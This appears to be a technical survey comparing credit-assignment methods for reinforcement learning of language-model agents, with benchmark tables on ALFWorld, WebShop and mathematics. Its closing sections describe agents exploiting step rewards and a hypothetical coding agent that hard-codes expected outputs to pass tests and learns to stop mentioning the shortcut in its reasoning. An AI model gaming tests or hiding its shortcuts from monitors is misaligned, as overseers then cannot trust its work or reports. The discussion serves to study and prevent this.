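For an agent, scoring every turn of a 50-turn ALFWorld attempt with nine continuations per turn would take as much generation as about 220 more full attempts, if each continuation ran to turn 50. The environment must also return to its earlier state, and Zhang points out that feeding a transcript back to the model does not do this. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which explores specialised desktop software, notes that when successive states are reached by replaying actions, the number of replayed actions grows with the square of the attempt's length. For 50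 turns, that means replaying about 1,200 actions. OS-Wizard therefore saves snapshots of the virtual machine at promising states and replays only the actions since the nearest snapshot.

When an environment allows exact restoration, sampling can try two actions from the same restored state and continue in the same way after each. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the difference between the actions' effects. Critics and hindsight ratios lack this guarantee and are only proxies for that difference until someone checks them against real continuations.

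### Attempts that pass through the same state

GiGPO, the source of RELACE's state matching, makes a similar comparison using attempts the agent has already made. For each action taken in a recurring state, it discounts the final reward once for each remaining turn and subtracts the average discounted reward for that state. It then optionally divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

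Two attempts at a task can include three clicks on the same page of search results. One attempt opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. The other clicks "Next page" and fails. With a discount of 0.95, if the right click has a return of 1, the wrong click two turns earlier has 0.90 and "Next page" has 0. The average is 0.63, so GiGPO's credits before any division are +0.37, +0.27 and −0.63. The order is correct, as Feng and colleagues emphasise with a similar example, but GiGPO still reinforces the wrong click because its credit is positive.

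GiGPO costs almost nothing. Matching states and computing the extra credit took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper gives the figure as less than 0.002%, which seems to confuse a fraction with a percentage.) Feng and colleagues also trained PPO in the same setup:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
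| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without dividing | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The critic did much worse than GRPO with the small model on ALFWorld and slightly better with the larger one. GiGPO beat both everywhere.

Its weakness is that it depends on matching states. Fewer than 35% of the groups in ALFWorld contained only one action, so most states recurred. Even when states match, the comparison cannot distinguish between actions with equal returns. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the earlier context to match, and reports that the comparison then gives zero credit to 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps. *MileGPO* (2026) reports that about 74% of transitions in both environments involve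 shared states. Ranking actions by their distance from the goal, as a related method does, still leaves 54.4% of same-state pairs tied in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop.

Matches are rarer when an agent searches for information, because few searches return the same text. *KnowGPO* (2026) grouped steps whose retrieved text had a similarity score of at least 0.9, and 79.4% of the groups contained only one step. Matching by similarity also creates false matches. One pair of steps had a similarity of 0.987, although one agent had established 8 of the 12 conditions it needed and the other had established none.

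Even when the visible page matches exactly, the agent's situation can differ. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that attempts can reach the same state with different histories, so the agent responds to different prompts. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) provides 800 pairs of cases that look the same to the model, but where a hidden difference, such as the contents of the clipboard, changes what the same action does.

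The comparison is also noisy, as *AdaStep* (2026) observes. With one attempt at each of the two actions, whose success rates are 60% and 20%, the better action wins the comparison 48% of the time, loses 8% of the time and ties 44% of the time.

### A critic that reads other attempts

Critics might be more accurate if they had more information. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic, but not the policy, other attempts at the same problem, each labelled with its reward. The average of those rewards estimates V at the start, and the attempts show the critic both what a right answer looks like and how the policy tends to go wrong.

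The critic must not see the rest of the attempt it is scoring, or its outcome. If it did, its best prediction of the reward would be the reward itself, and the final reward minus V would be zero at every token. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training such a critic, whose training loss fell to zero and whose predictions had no correlation with useful token values. More generally, any extra information the critic sees must not depend on the action being scored, given the state before it. Hindsight scoring depends on the information this rule forbids. *Le Critique* (2026), which also studies critics with extra information, makes the same distinction and notes that distilling from such information gives training a biased objective.

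The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem. To measure the critic's error, the researchers took nine points in each of 16 attempts and sampled eight continuations from each point. In the middle third of attempts, the squared error was 0.29 for an ordinary critic and 0.12 for one given other attempts in its prompt. The ordinary critic was worse than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error cannot exceed 0.25. Adding more attempts to the prompt had diminishing returns, and the fitted curve implies that each doubling lowers the critic's loss by about 10%.

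They then trained the policy on 1,024 attempts:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5% | 45.6% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% | 79.6% |
| OPSD | 20.0% | 53.4% | 76.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% | 71.5% |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% | 79.8% |
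| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Setting λ = 0, so that all the credit comes from changes in the critic's predictions, worsened results with the ordinary critic and greatly improved them with the better-informed one. The comparison between these two critics is the cleanest in the table because both learned from the same stored attempts, whereas GRPO and OPSD had no critic and so did not benefit from that data. The 1,024 stored attempts also understate the data needed, since each came from a problem with a whole group of graded attempts. If all 32 attempts reached their limit of 32,000 tokens, the critic's input would be about a million tokens long.

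Manvi and colleagues attribute the weak results at λ = 0.99 to relying mostly on the final reward, but this is doubtful for long solutions. For a token 1,000 places from the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the token's credit still comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions over the next few hundred tokens. The large effect of λ therefore needs another explanation. The study also kept the critic fixed while the policy trained, so it doesn't show whether the critic would stay accurate over a long run.

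### A critic and a self-teacher with the same solution

Value-Augmented Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (VASPO) uses a critic and hindsight-style scoring together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, show a worked solution to both the critic and the self-teacher. The critic predicts whether the student will succeed without the solution, while the self-teacher scores the student's tokens. Each training step works as follows:

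1. The student writes its answers, and an automatic check gives each a reward of 0 or 1.
2. The critic trains on these new answers, then predicts V at every token again.
3. Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the new V, which is the λ = 1 case.
4. If a token's advantage is positive, VASPO multiplies it by RLSD's clipped weight at full strength. It skips tokens on which the student and self-teacher almost exactly agree.

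Because λ is 1, a correct critic gives every token in a failed answer a negative or zero advantage. VASPO therefore cannot reinforce good steps in failed answers, and the self-teacher affects only successful ones.

Each mathematics score is an average over six benchmarks. The logic task is Knights and Knaves, in which the model works out who is lying. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, OLMo3-7B | Logic, Qwen3-4B |
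|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.8% | 29.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 51.6% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 50.6% | 31.6% | 59.2% |
| OPSD | 34.8% | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| RLSD | 50.9% | 32.5% | 60.3% |
| VASPO | 53.2% | 33.4% | 60.8% |

An ablation on four of the mathematics benchmarks suggests that most of the gain came from the critic. PPO averaged 53.5%, giving its critic the solution raised this to 55.7%, and adding the self-teacher raised it to 56.3%. In logic, the self-teacher contributed more than the critic, adding 1.2 points compared with 0.5. Wu and colleagues did not test the self-teacher's weights with an ordinary critic.

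Giving the critic the solution made its predictions worse near the start of an answer and better near the end, especially in wrong answers. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that when only the critic had the reference answer, training rewards rose faster but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting to a small dataset.

VASPO's timings give a rare direct comparison of running time. In each step, the self-teacher's scoring took 22 seconds, while the critic's two rounds of prediction and its training took 102 seconds. Writing the answers took 192 seconds. Before reinforcement learning began, the critic also had to be trained on eight answers to each of 103,022 mathematics problems. PPO had the same preparation, but DAPO and RLSD did not need it.

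### Trying out a successful action

A hindsight score suggests that another action would have been better, and the most direct check is to try that action. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, do this with a method called TriGRPO:

1. In ALFWorld, the agent starts eight attempts at a task. When one succeeds, TriGRPO stores the actions it took and the states in which it took them.
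2. If another attempt reaches one of those states and is about to do something different, TriGRPO copies the environment at that point.
3. It inserts the successful action in the copy, and the agent continues from there on its own. The original attempt continues as well. Each task can have up to 12 finished attempts in total.
4. The branch's reward minus the original attempt's reward becomes the credit for the agent's later actions in the branch. With a 0/1 reward, this is −1, 0 or +1.
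5. The agent also learns to imitate the inserted action.

Zhao and colleagues prove that replacing the agent's action with one drawn from its successful attempts raises the chance of success, on average, by the variance of Q divided by V. Russo derived the same gain for success conditioning, and here it is applied to a single decision. On the page where the shopping agent chooses a size, the variance of Q is 0.15 and V is 0.60, so the chance of success rises by 0.25, from 0.60 to 0.85.

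As the paper describes it, TriGRPO tries each suggested action in a branch, but the agent imitates the action whether or not the branch succeeds. One branch would be weak evidence anyway, for the same reason that a single comparison under GiGPO is noisy.

TriGRPO also compares each ordinary attempt's reward with past rewards on the same task and type of task, much as HP-RLVR uses past rewards as its baseline. If all the attempts fail, there is no successful action to insert, but this baseline still gives them negative credit. Every token in an attempt gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't show which action caused the failure.

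An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld separates the parts:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.9% |
| GiGPO | 87.6% |
| GiGPO with the past-reward baseline | 89.5% |
| TriGRPO without the past-reward baseline | 81.9% |
| TriGRPO without credit from branches | 89.8% |
| TriGRPO | 93.8% |

The past-reward baseline accounts for 11.9 points and the credit from branches for 4.0, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The version without branch credit still imitated the inserted actions, so the ablation does not measure the branches' total contribution. Each score comes from whichever of 31 checkpoints did best on the test tasks, which tends to inflate the scores.

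TriGRPO also led with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, at 88.3% and 93.8%. The GRPO and GiGPO scores in those comparisons match, to the decimal, those Feng and colleagues published for every type of chore, so they probably don't come from new runs. With a model from another family, TriGRPO scored lower than GiGPO (84.4% against 87.5%) but used 26% fewer tokens.

The gains were largest on hard tasks. On 40 test tasks that the untrained 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 trials, the agent trained with TriGRPO succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the agent trained with GRPO. Neither agent was helped by inserted actions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs exact matches and an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out tasks with irreversible actions.

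### Costs and errors side by side

The costs in this table are in addition to those of generating the attempts and updating the policy.

| Method | What it estimates | Extra forward passes | Extra generation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight scoring | Change in a token's or action's probability | One or two per attempt | None, unless a model writes feedback | Little, or a frozen copy of the model |
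| Ordinary critic | V | Predictions and critic training | None | A second model and its optimiser |
| VinePPO | V | None | K continuations from each scored point | Little |
| GiGPO | Return compared with others from the same state | None | None | Almost none |
| In-Context Value Learning | V, given other attempts | Predictions over a very long input | A group of graded attempts per problem | A critic and a long context |
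| VASPO | V, given a solution, and the self-teacher's preference | Critic predictions and training, plus self-teacher scoring | Answers for training the critic beforehand | A critic and a copy of the model |
| TriGRPO | Difference in reward between two branches | None | Up to four more endings per group of eight | Saved environment states |

The methods also make different kinds of error:

| Method | Main source of bias | Variance | If every attempt fails |
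|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight scoring | Preferences unrelated to success | Low if the score sets the credit, higher if the reward does | Can learn if the score sets the direction, but not if it only scales GRPO's credit |
| Ordinary critic | Wrong predictions, mainly at low λ | Low at λ = 0, high at λ = 1 | Can learn from predictions based on other tasks |
| VinePPO | None | Falls in proportion to 1/K | Learns only if some continuations succeed |
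| GiGPO | States that match only on the surface | High in small groups | No signal |
| In-Context Value Learning | Wrong predictions | Low at λ = 0 | Untested, as training used only problems with mixed results |
| VASPO | The self-teacher's weights | High, since λ = 1 | Can learn from the critic, without the self-teacher |
| TriGRPO | Imitation of lucky actions and inexact matches | High, with one branch per comparison | Gives a uniform penalty from past rewards |

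### Which method suits which task?

GiGPO is a sensible default for simulated environments in which states often recur. It adds almost no computation, and hindsight scoring has not clearly beaten it. For example, HCAPO's one-point lead on WebShop disappears if GiGPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and RELACE's larger lead comes from a comparison that also changed other settings.

Sampling is the better choice when continuations are short, the environment can return to earlier states and a few decisions matter a lot. Using hindsight scores to decide where to sample could reduce the number of continuations needed. Sampling nine continuations before and nine after each of the three turns with the largest likelihood gaps would take at most 54, compared with about 440 to cover every turn of a 50-turn attempt. This approach would miss any important turn that the self-teacher did not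 identify.

A critic suits long training runs with spare memory, particularly when states rarely recur and the agent can attempt each task only once. If several graded attempts per problem are already available, In-Context Value Learning provides the strongest evidence for using a critic, but only for one small model on mathematics.

Hindsight scoring has the clearest advantage when the agent cannot undo its actions, no two attempts reach the same state, and the environment's response shows what went wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VASPO's critic cannot use that response to judge the actions that led to it, and they have tested VASPO only on single answers.

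All the direct comparisons of critics and self-teachers use mathematics or logic puzzles. In the VASPO experiments, RLSD beat PPO by 0.3 to 1.2 points without a critic. DAPO, which uses neither a critic nor a self-teacher, beat both on mathematics with Qwen3-4B. OPSD did slightly better than PPO on AIME 2025 in the experiments by Manvi and colleagues but far worse in those by Wu and colleagues. None of the papers on VinePPO, In-Context Value Learning, VASPO and TriGRPO compares hindsight scoring with sampled continuations for agents.

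## How does hindsight scoring compare with process reward models?

A process reward model scores each intermediate step of an attempt, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished result. Process reward models and hindsight scoring can both divide credit among steps, but hindsight scoring shows the policy the outcome of the attempt, while a process reward model receives only the steps so far and must learn from earlier examples which steps are promising. A process reward model can therefore score an action before the outcome is known, so an agent can use it to choose between actions in the middle of a task.

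### From human labels to sampled outcomes

Early process reward models learned from human judgements. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), a well-known example, used human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, each step is labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. The model learns to predict that label at the end of the step, and the training loss excludes all other tokens.

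A correct step is not always useful. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. Correctness fits agents' actions even less well, as in the example Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give in *AgentPRM* of clicking the wrong button on a website and then returning with the back button.

Sampling doesn't require annotators or a judgment of whether each action is correct. Xi and colleagues compare against a version based on the Math-Shepherd method, in which the policy continues 16 times from the state after each action. The action's label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

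That rule can hide a serious mistake. In the failed sneaker purchase, the agent still succeeds 10% of the time after selecting size 8. The chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, so the mistake would usually get the same label as the good search. Only the click on "Buy" would always get a 0. Averaging the 16 results, as VinePPO does, would preserve the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of success.

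### Promise and progress

AgentPRM predicts Q, which Xi and colleagues call an action's promise. They define an action's progress as the change in Q from the previous action. If each action has only one possible result, progress equals the advantage. In the failed purchase, selecting size 8 has a promise of 0.10 and a progress of −0.50.

The model trains on both at once. Let M be its prediction for an action, Q̂ the training target, and Δ the change since the previous action. The loss is the average of

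½(M − Q̂)² + β(ΔM − ΔQ̂)²

with β set to 1. The targets come from 16 complete attempts per task. The last action's target is the attempt's final reward, and earlier targets combine the model's own predictions through generalized advantage estimation, as in a critic. This needs no continuations from intermediate states.

Xi and colleagues tested the model mainly as a guide for search. At every turn, the agent proposes eight next actions for each of eight partial attempts, and AgentPRM picks the eight best to continue. The tests covered 100 tasks in WebShop, 90 in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and 97 in TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter agent and show average reward for BabyAI and success rates for the other two.

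| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Imitating its own successes, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The process value model is trained to predict the attempt's final reward at every step. AgentPRM's lead over it is large on WebShop and negligible on BabyAI. The search also uses far more computation than a single attempt. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on TextCraft, it only matched the 32.9% that the agent reached without search after imitating its own successes.

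Labels from continuations required 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and led to lower scores (70.5 and 88.3). The any-success rule, rather than sampling, may explain some of that deficit. Removing the progress term also lowered performance.

There is less evidence on training. Xi and colleagues report that PPO improved faster and more steadily on BabyAI and TextCraft with AgentPRM's scores than with the other reward models, but they did not compare AgentPRM with GiGPO or any hindsight method.

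### Step scores from two models

Implicit process rewards do without step labels entirely. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that a model trained to predict only final outcomes can also score individual steps, if its prediction has the right form. The form is a log-ratio:

score of a response = β × ln( π_φ(response) / π_ref(response) )

Here π_φ is the language model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is a sum of token scores, each equal to β ln(π_φ / π_ref) for that token. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement.

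PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, keeps training this model alongside the policy:

1. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and an automatic check grades them.
2. PRIME discards problems on which the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.
3. The reward model scores every token, then updates so that its total score predicts the grade.
4. Each token's credit combines the outcome reward with the token scores from that point onwards, after subtracting a baseline from each.

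After 240 steps of training on mathematics and code with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so training was still about twice as fast overall. The reward model had to be updated during training, because a version trained beforehand and then frozen started out accurate but became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the policy changed.

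*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that token scores are too noisy for long agent attempts, so its method, iStar, scores whole turns. iStar trains π_φ to prefer successful attempts to failed ones and uses the most recent policy as the reference. With a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the success rate was 80.1% for GRPO, 81.5% for PRIME, 84.1% for GiGPO and 86.5% for iStar. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.7 to 3.9 points, so iStar's lead over GiGPO is uncertain.

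The likelihood gap is a log-ratio too, but what changes between its two probabilities is the context, not the model:

| Score | Upper probability | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | Current policy with the hindsight context | Current policy without it |
| PRIME | Model trained to predict outcomes | Frozen reference model |
| iStar | Model trained to prefer successes | Recent policy |
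| Progress advantage | Agent after reinforcement learning | The model it started from |

The two kinds of ratio can be equal. In the earlier two-action example, comparing a copy of the agent trained on its own successes with the original agent gives a log-ratio of +0.41 for action a, which is also the exact likelihood gap.

The self-teacher can use an error message that followed the action, but it can also raise an action's score merely because the hidden text repeats that action. A ratio between two models avoids this problem because neither model's input includes what came next. The ratio therefore can't use evidence that appears only later, and it requires a second set of weights.

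### Reading progress from a trained agent

The last row of the table comes from *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, June 2026). Developers often release both a finished model and an earlier version, and the paper scores each step by the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, without any new training.

The theory concerns an agent trained to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from its starting model. Oh and colleagues prove that for the best possible such agent,

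β × ln( π_trained(a | s) / π_start(a | s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* and V* include the KL penalty and describe the trained agent's future behaviour. The formula holds even when the environment responds randomly. For the two-action example with β = 1, the best agent chooses a about 60% of the time, and the scores are +0.18 for a and −0.22 for b. The true advantages under the original policy are +0.20 and −0.20. In longer tasks the difference can be greater, because a step that the starting model could not follow up may be valuable to the trained agent.

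Real models may not meet these conditions. Many training methods have no KL penalty and only clip each update. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping similarly keeps the policy close to its reference, but PPO and GRPO clip relative to the policy that generated the latest attempts, which changes during training, so the final model can end up far from where it started. The public "base" version is often not the exact starting point, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check how close the released models are to the optimum.

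They tested the score by having an agent make eight attempts at each task and selecting the one with the highest score. The figures are averages over four agent benchmarks, including WebShop and the airline part of τ²-bench:

| Selection | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| One attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
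| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect selection | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The score beat the single attempt only on WebShop and the airline tasks. Of the other two benchmarks, it did no better on one and worse on the other. For each task, Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores, which favours their method, though they report that one fixed choice still beat the baselines.

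A smaller experiment shows how much the reference model matters. It used an agent trained for the experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so the true starting model was known. With that model as the reference, using the score to select from 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles yielded a successful attempt every time. With an earlier base model as the reference, this method beat random selection by only 4.1 points.

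These tests cover choosing between finished attempts, not training. Training with the score would also require an agent that has already learned similar tasks, whereas a self-teacher can start from the current policy.

### Rubrics and self-assessment

A rubric can state directly what counts as progress. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, have a language model write one for each type of task before training. It has three kinds of item:

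- **Evidence** items reward finding relevant information.
- **Execution** items reward meeting a requirement or subgoal.
- **Invalidity** items penalise commands that the environment cannot carry out.

TRCA gives each turn two rewards, one based on all the items the turn satisfies and the other on only the positive items that no earlier turn satisfied. It adds them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, includes the final reward, and compares the discounted totals of turns that started from similar states, much as GiGPO does. No language model judges the turns during training.

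The motivation is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. When Zhang and colleagues sampled attempts from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. In the sneaker errand, a rubric could reward the good search even if all eight purchases failed. It would neither reward nor penalize selecting size 8, because that is a valid command. That choice would look bad only when compared with an attempt that selected size 9.

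TRCA is one of the few alternatives with published scores beside those of a hindsight method:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

The comparison with GiGPO and HCAPO is weak because their scores match the ones in their original papers. That probably explains why GRPO beats both on WebShop here, although both papers found the opposite. HCAPO with smoothing also scored 96.9% on ALFWorld with the larger model, higher than TRCA. On questions that require a search engine, TRCA led HCAPO by 1.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points with a 3-billion-parameter model.

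In Self-Guide, the agent writes a short assessment of whether its attempt is on track before each action, then acts with that assessment in its context. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) turns positive, neutral and negative assessments into rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The reward has no effect for the first 40 training steps, rises to full strength by step 50, and fades out between steps 70 and 80.

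| Training | ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | WebShop, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.7% | 32.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| With written assessments | 81.3% | 49.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| With assessments and their reward | 89.8% | 56.3% | 96.9% | 78.1% |

On WebShop, most of the gain came from writing the assessments, before they were used as a reward. Wang and colleagues add up the assessments over an attempt and give the total to GRPO, so every token in the attempt still receives the same credit. The total can distinguish between eight failed attempts, but it can't give a good search more credit than a wrong choice of size in the same attempt.

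### When a step score becomes a reward

An added reward can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a training method rewarded the agent after each action with its chance of success at that point. Staying on the right product page, where that chance is 0.60, would earn 0.60 per turn, so ten turns of clicking back and forth would earn more than a successful purchase.

Rewarding progress avoids this, because leaving a page and returning to it makes no net progress. If progress is measured exactly, it adds up over a whole attempt to the final reward minus the initial chance of success, so it only counts the real reward a second time. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved more generally that rewards equal to the change in some function of the state, called potential-based rewards, leave the optimal policy unchanged, as long as the function has the same value at the end of every attempt.

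The newer methods do not meet that condition. PRIME's token scores add up to the reward model's score for the whole response, so they act as a second outcome reward that can be wrong. TRCA's rewards for newly satisfied items add up to the share of the rubric completed, and an agent keeps them even if it never buys anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their self-assessment reward is not potential-based and fade it out for that reason. With that reward at full strength, an attempt that fails after 15 positively assessed turns gets a total of 1.5, more than the maximum of 1.4 for a success in four turns.

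Errors in step scores also accumulate when the scores are summed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing lets a model exploit steps whose scores are wrongly high. PURE, one of the methods it covers, limits this by judging a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum.

Hindsight reweighting, as in RLSD, does not change the reward. Each weight changes the credit of its own token and does not add to the returns of earlier actions, so training does not steer the agent towards situations where it can collect high scores. Reweighting still changes the update, so a self-teacher with a consistent bias can push the policy in the wrong direction.

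| Approach | What it learns from | For a new kind of task | If a whole group fails | Main opening for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Human judgements | New labels | Can score each step | Mistakes in a fixed model |
| AgentPRM | Final rewards | New attempts and training | Can score each step | Mistakes in a fixed model |
| PRIME | Final rewards | Learns alongside the policy | Discards the group | Overrated responses, until the next update |
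| iStar | Successes paired with failures | Learns alongside the policy | Can use scores learned from other groups | Overrated turns, until the next update |
| Progress advantage | An agent's earlier training | No new training | Can score each step | Untested in training |
| TRCA | A written rubric | A new rubric | Rewards completed items | Completing items without finishing the task |
| Self-Guide | Final rewards and its own assessments | No new labels | Compares totals of assessments | Praising its own work |
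| Hindsight scoring | Final rewards and hindsight text | New hindsight text | Helps only if the score can set the direction | Wording that the self-teacher prefers |

The progress advantage's greatest strength is transfer. Gemma4-4B and its base version were able to score airline attempts by two other models, distinguishing successes from failures with AUCs of 0.754 and 0.727. Most of the evidence for the other process reward models comes from the kinds of task they were trained on.

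### Penalising what a model writes

Applying scores to an agent's written reasoning also risks training the agent to hide its shortcuts. If a penalty for shortcuts depends on what the agent writes, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

A process reward model that gives a low score to a reasoning step could teach an agent to hide its reasoning, and so could a hindsight score. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will hard-code the expected output, and the program passes its tests. A self-teacher given an ordinary solution would assign that sentence a low probability. RLSD would then give the sentence less credit than the surrounding text, but would still reinforce the shortcut because the attempt succeeded. Over time, the agent could learn to leave out the admission and keep the shortcut.

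The closest results on hindsight training concern wording and do not test this possibility. Kaur and colleagues found that words associated with checking became rarer after self-distillation, and Yang and colleagues found that models began to mention a solution they could not see. A proper test would train one agent with hindsight weights and one without on tasks with known shortcuts, then count how often each takes a shortcut without mentioning it. SERL would make a useful third case because it applies hindsight only to command tokens and so puts no such pressure on the reasoning.
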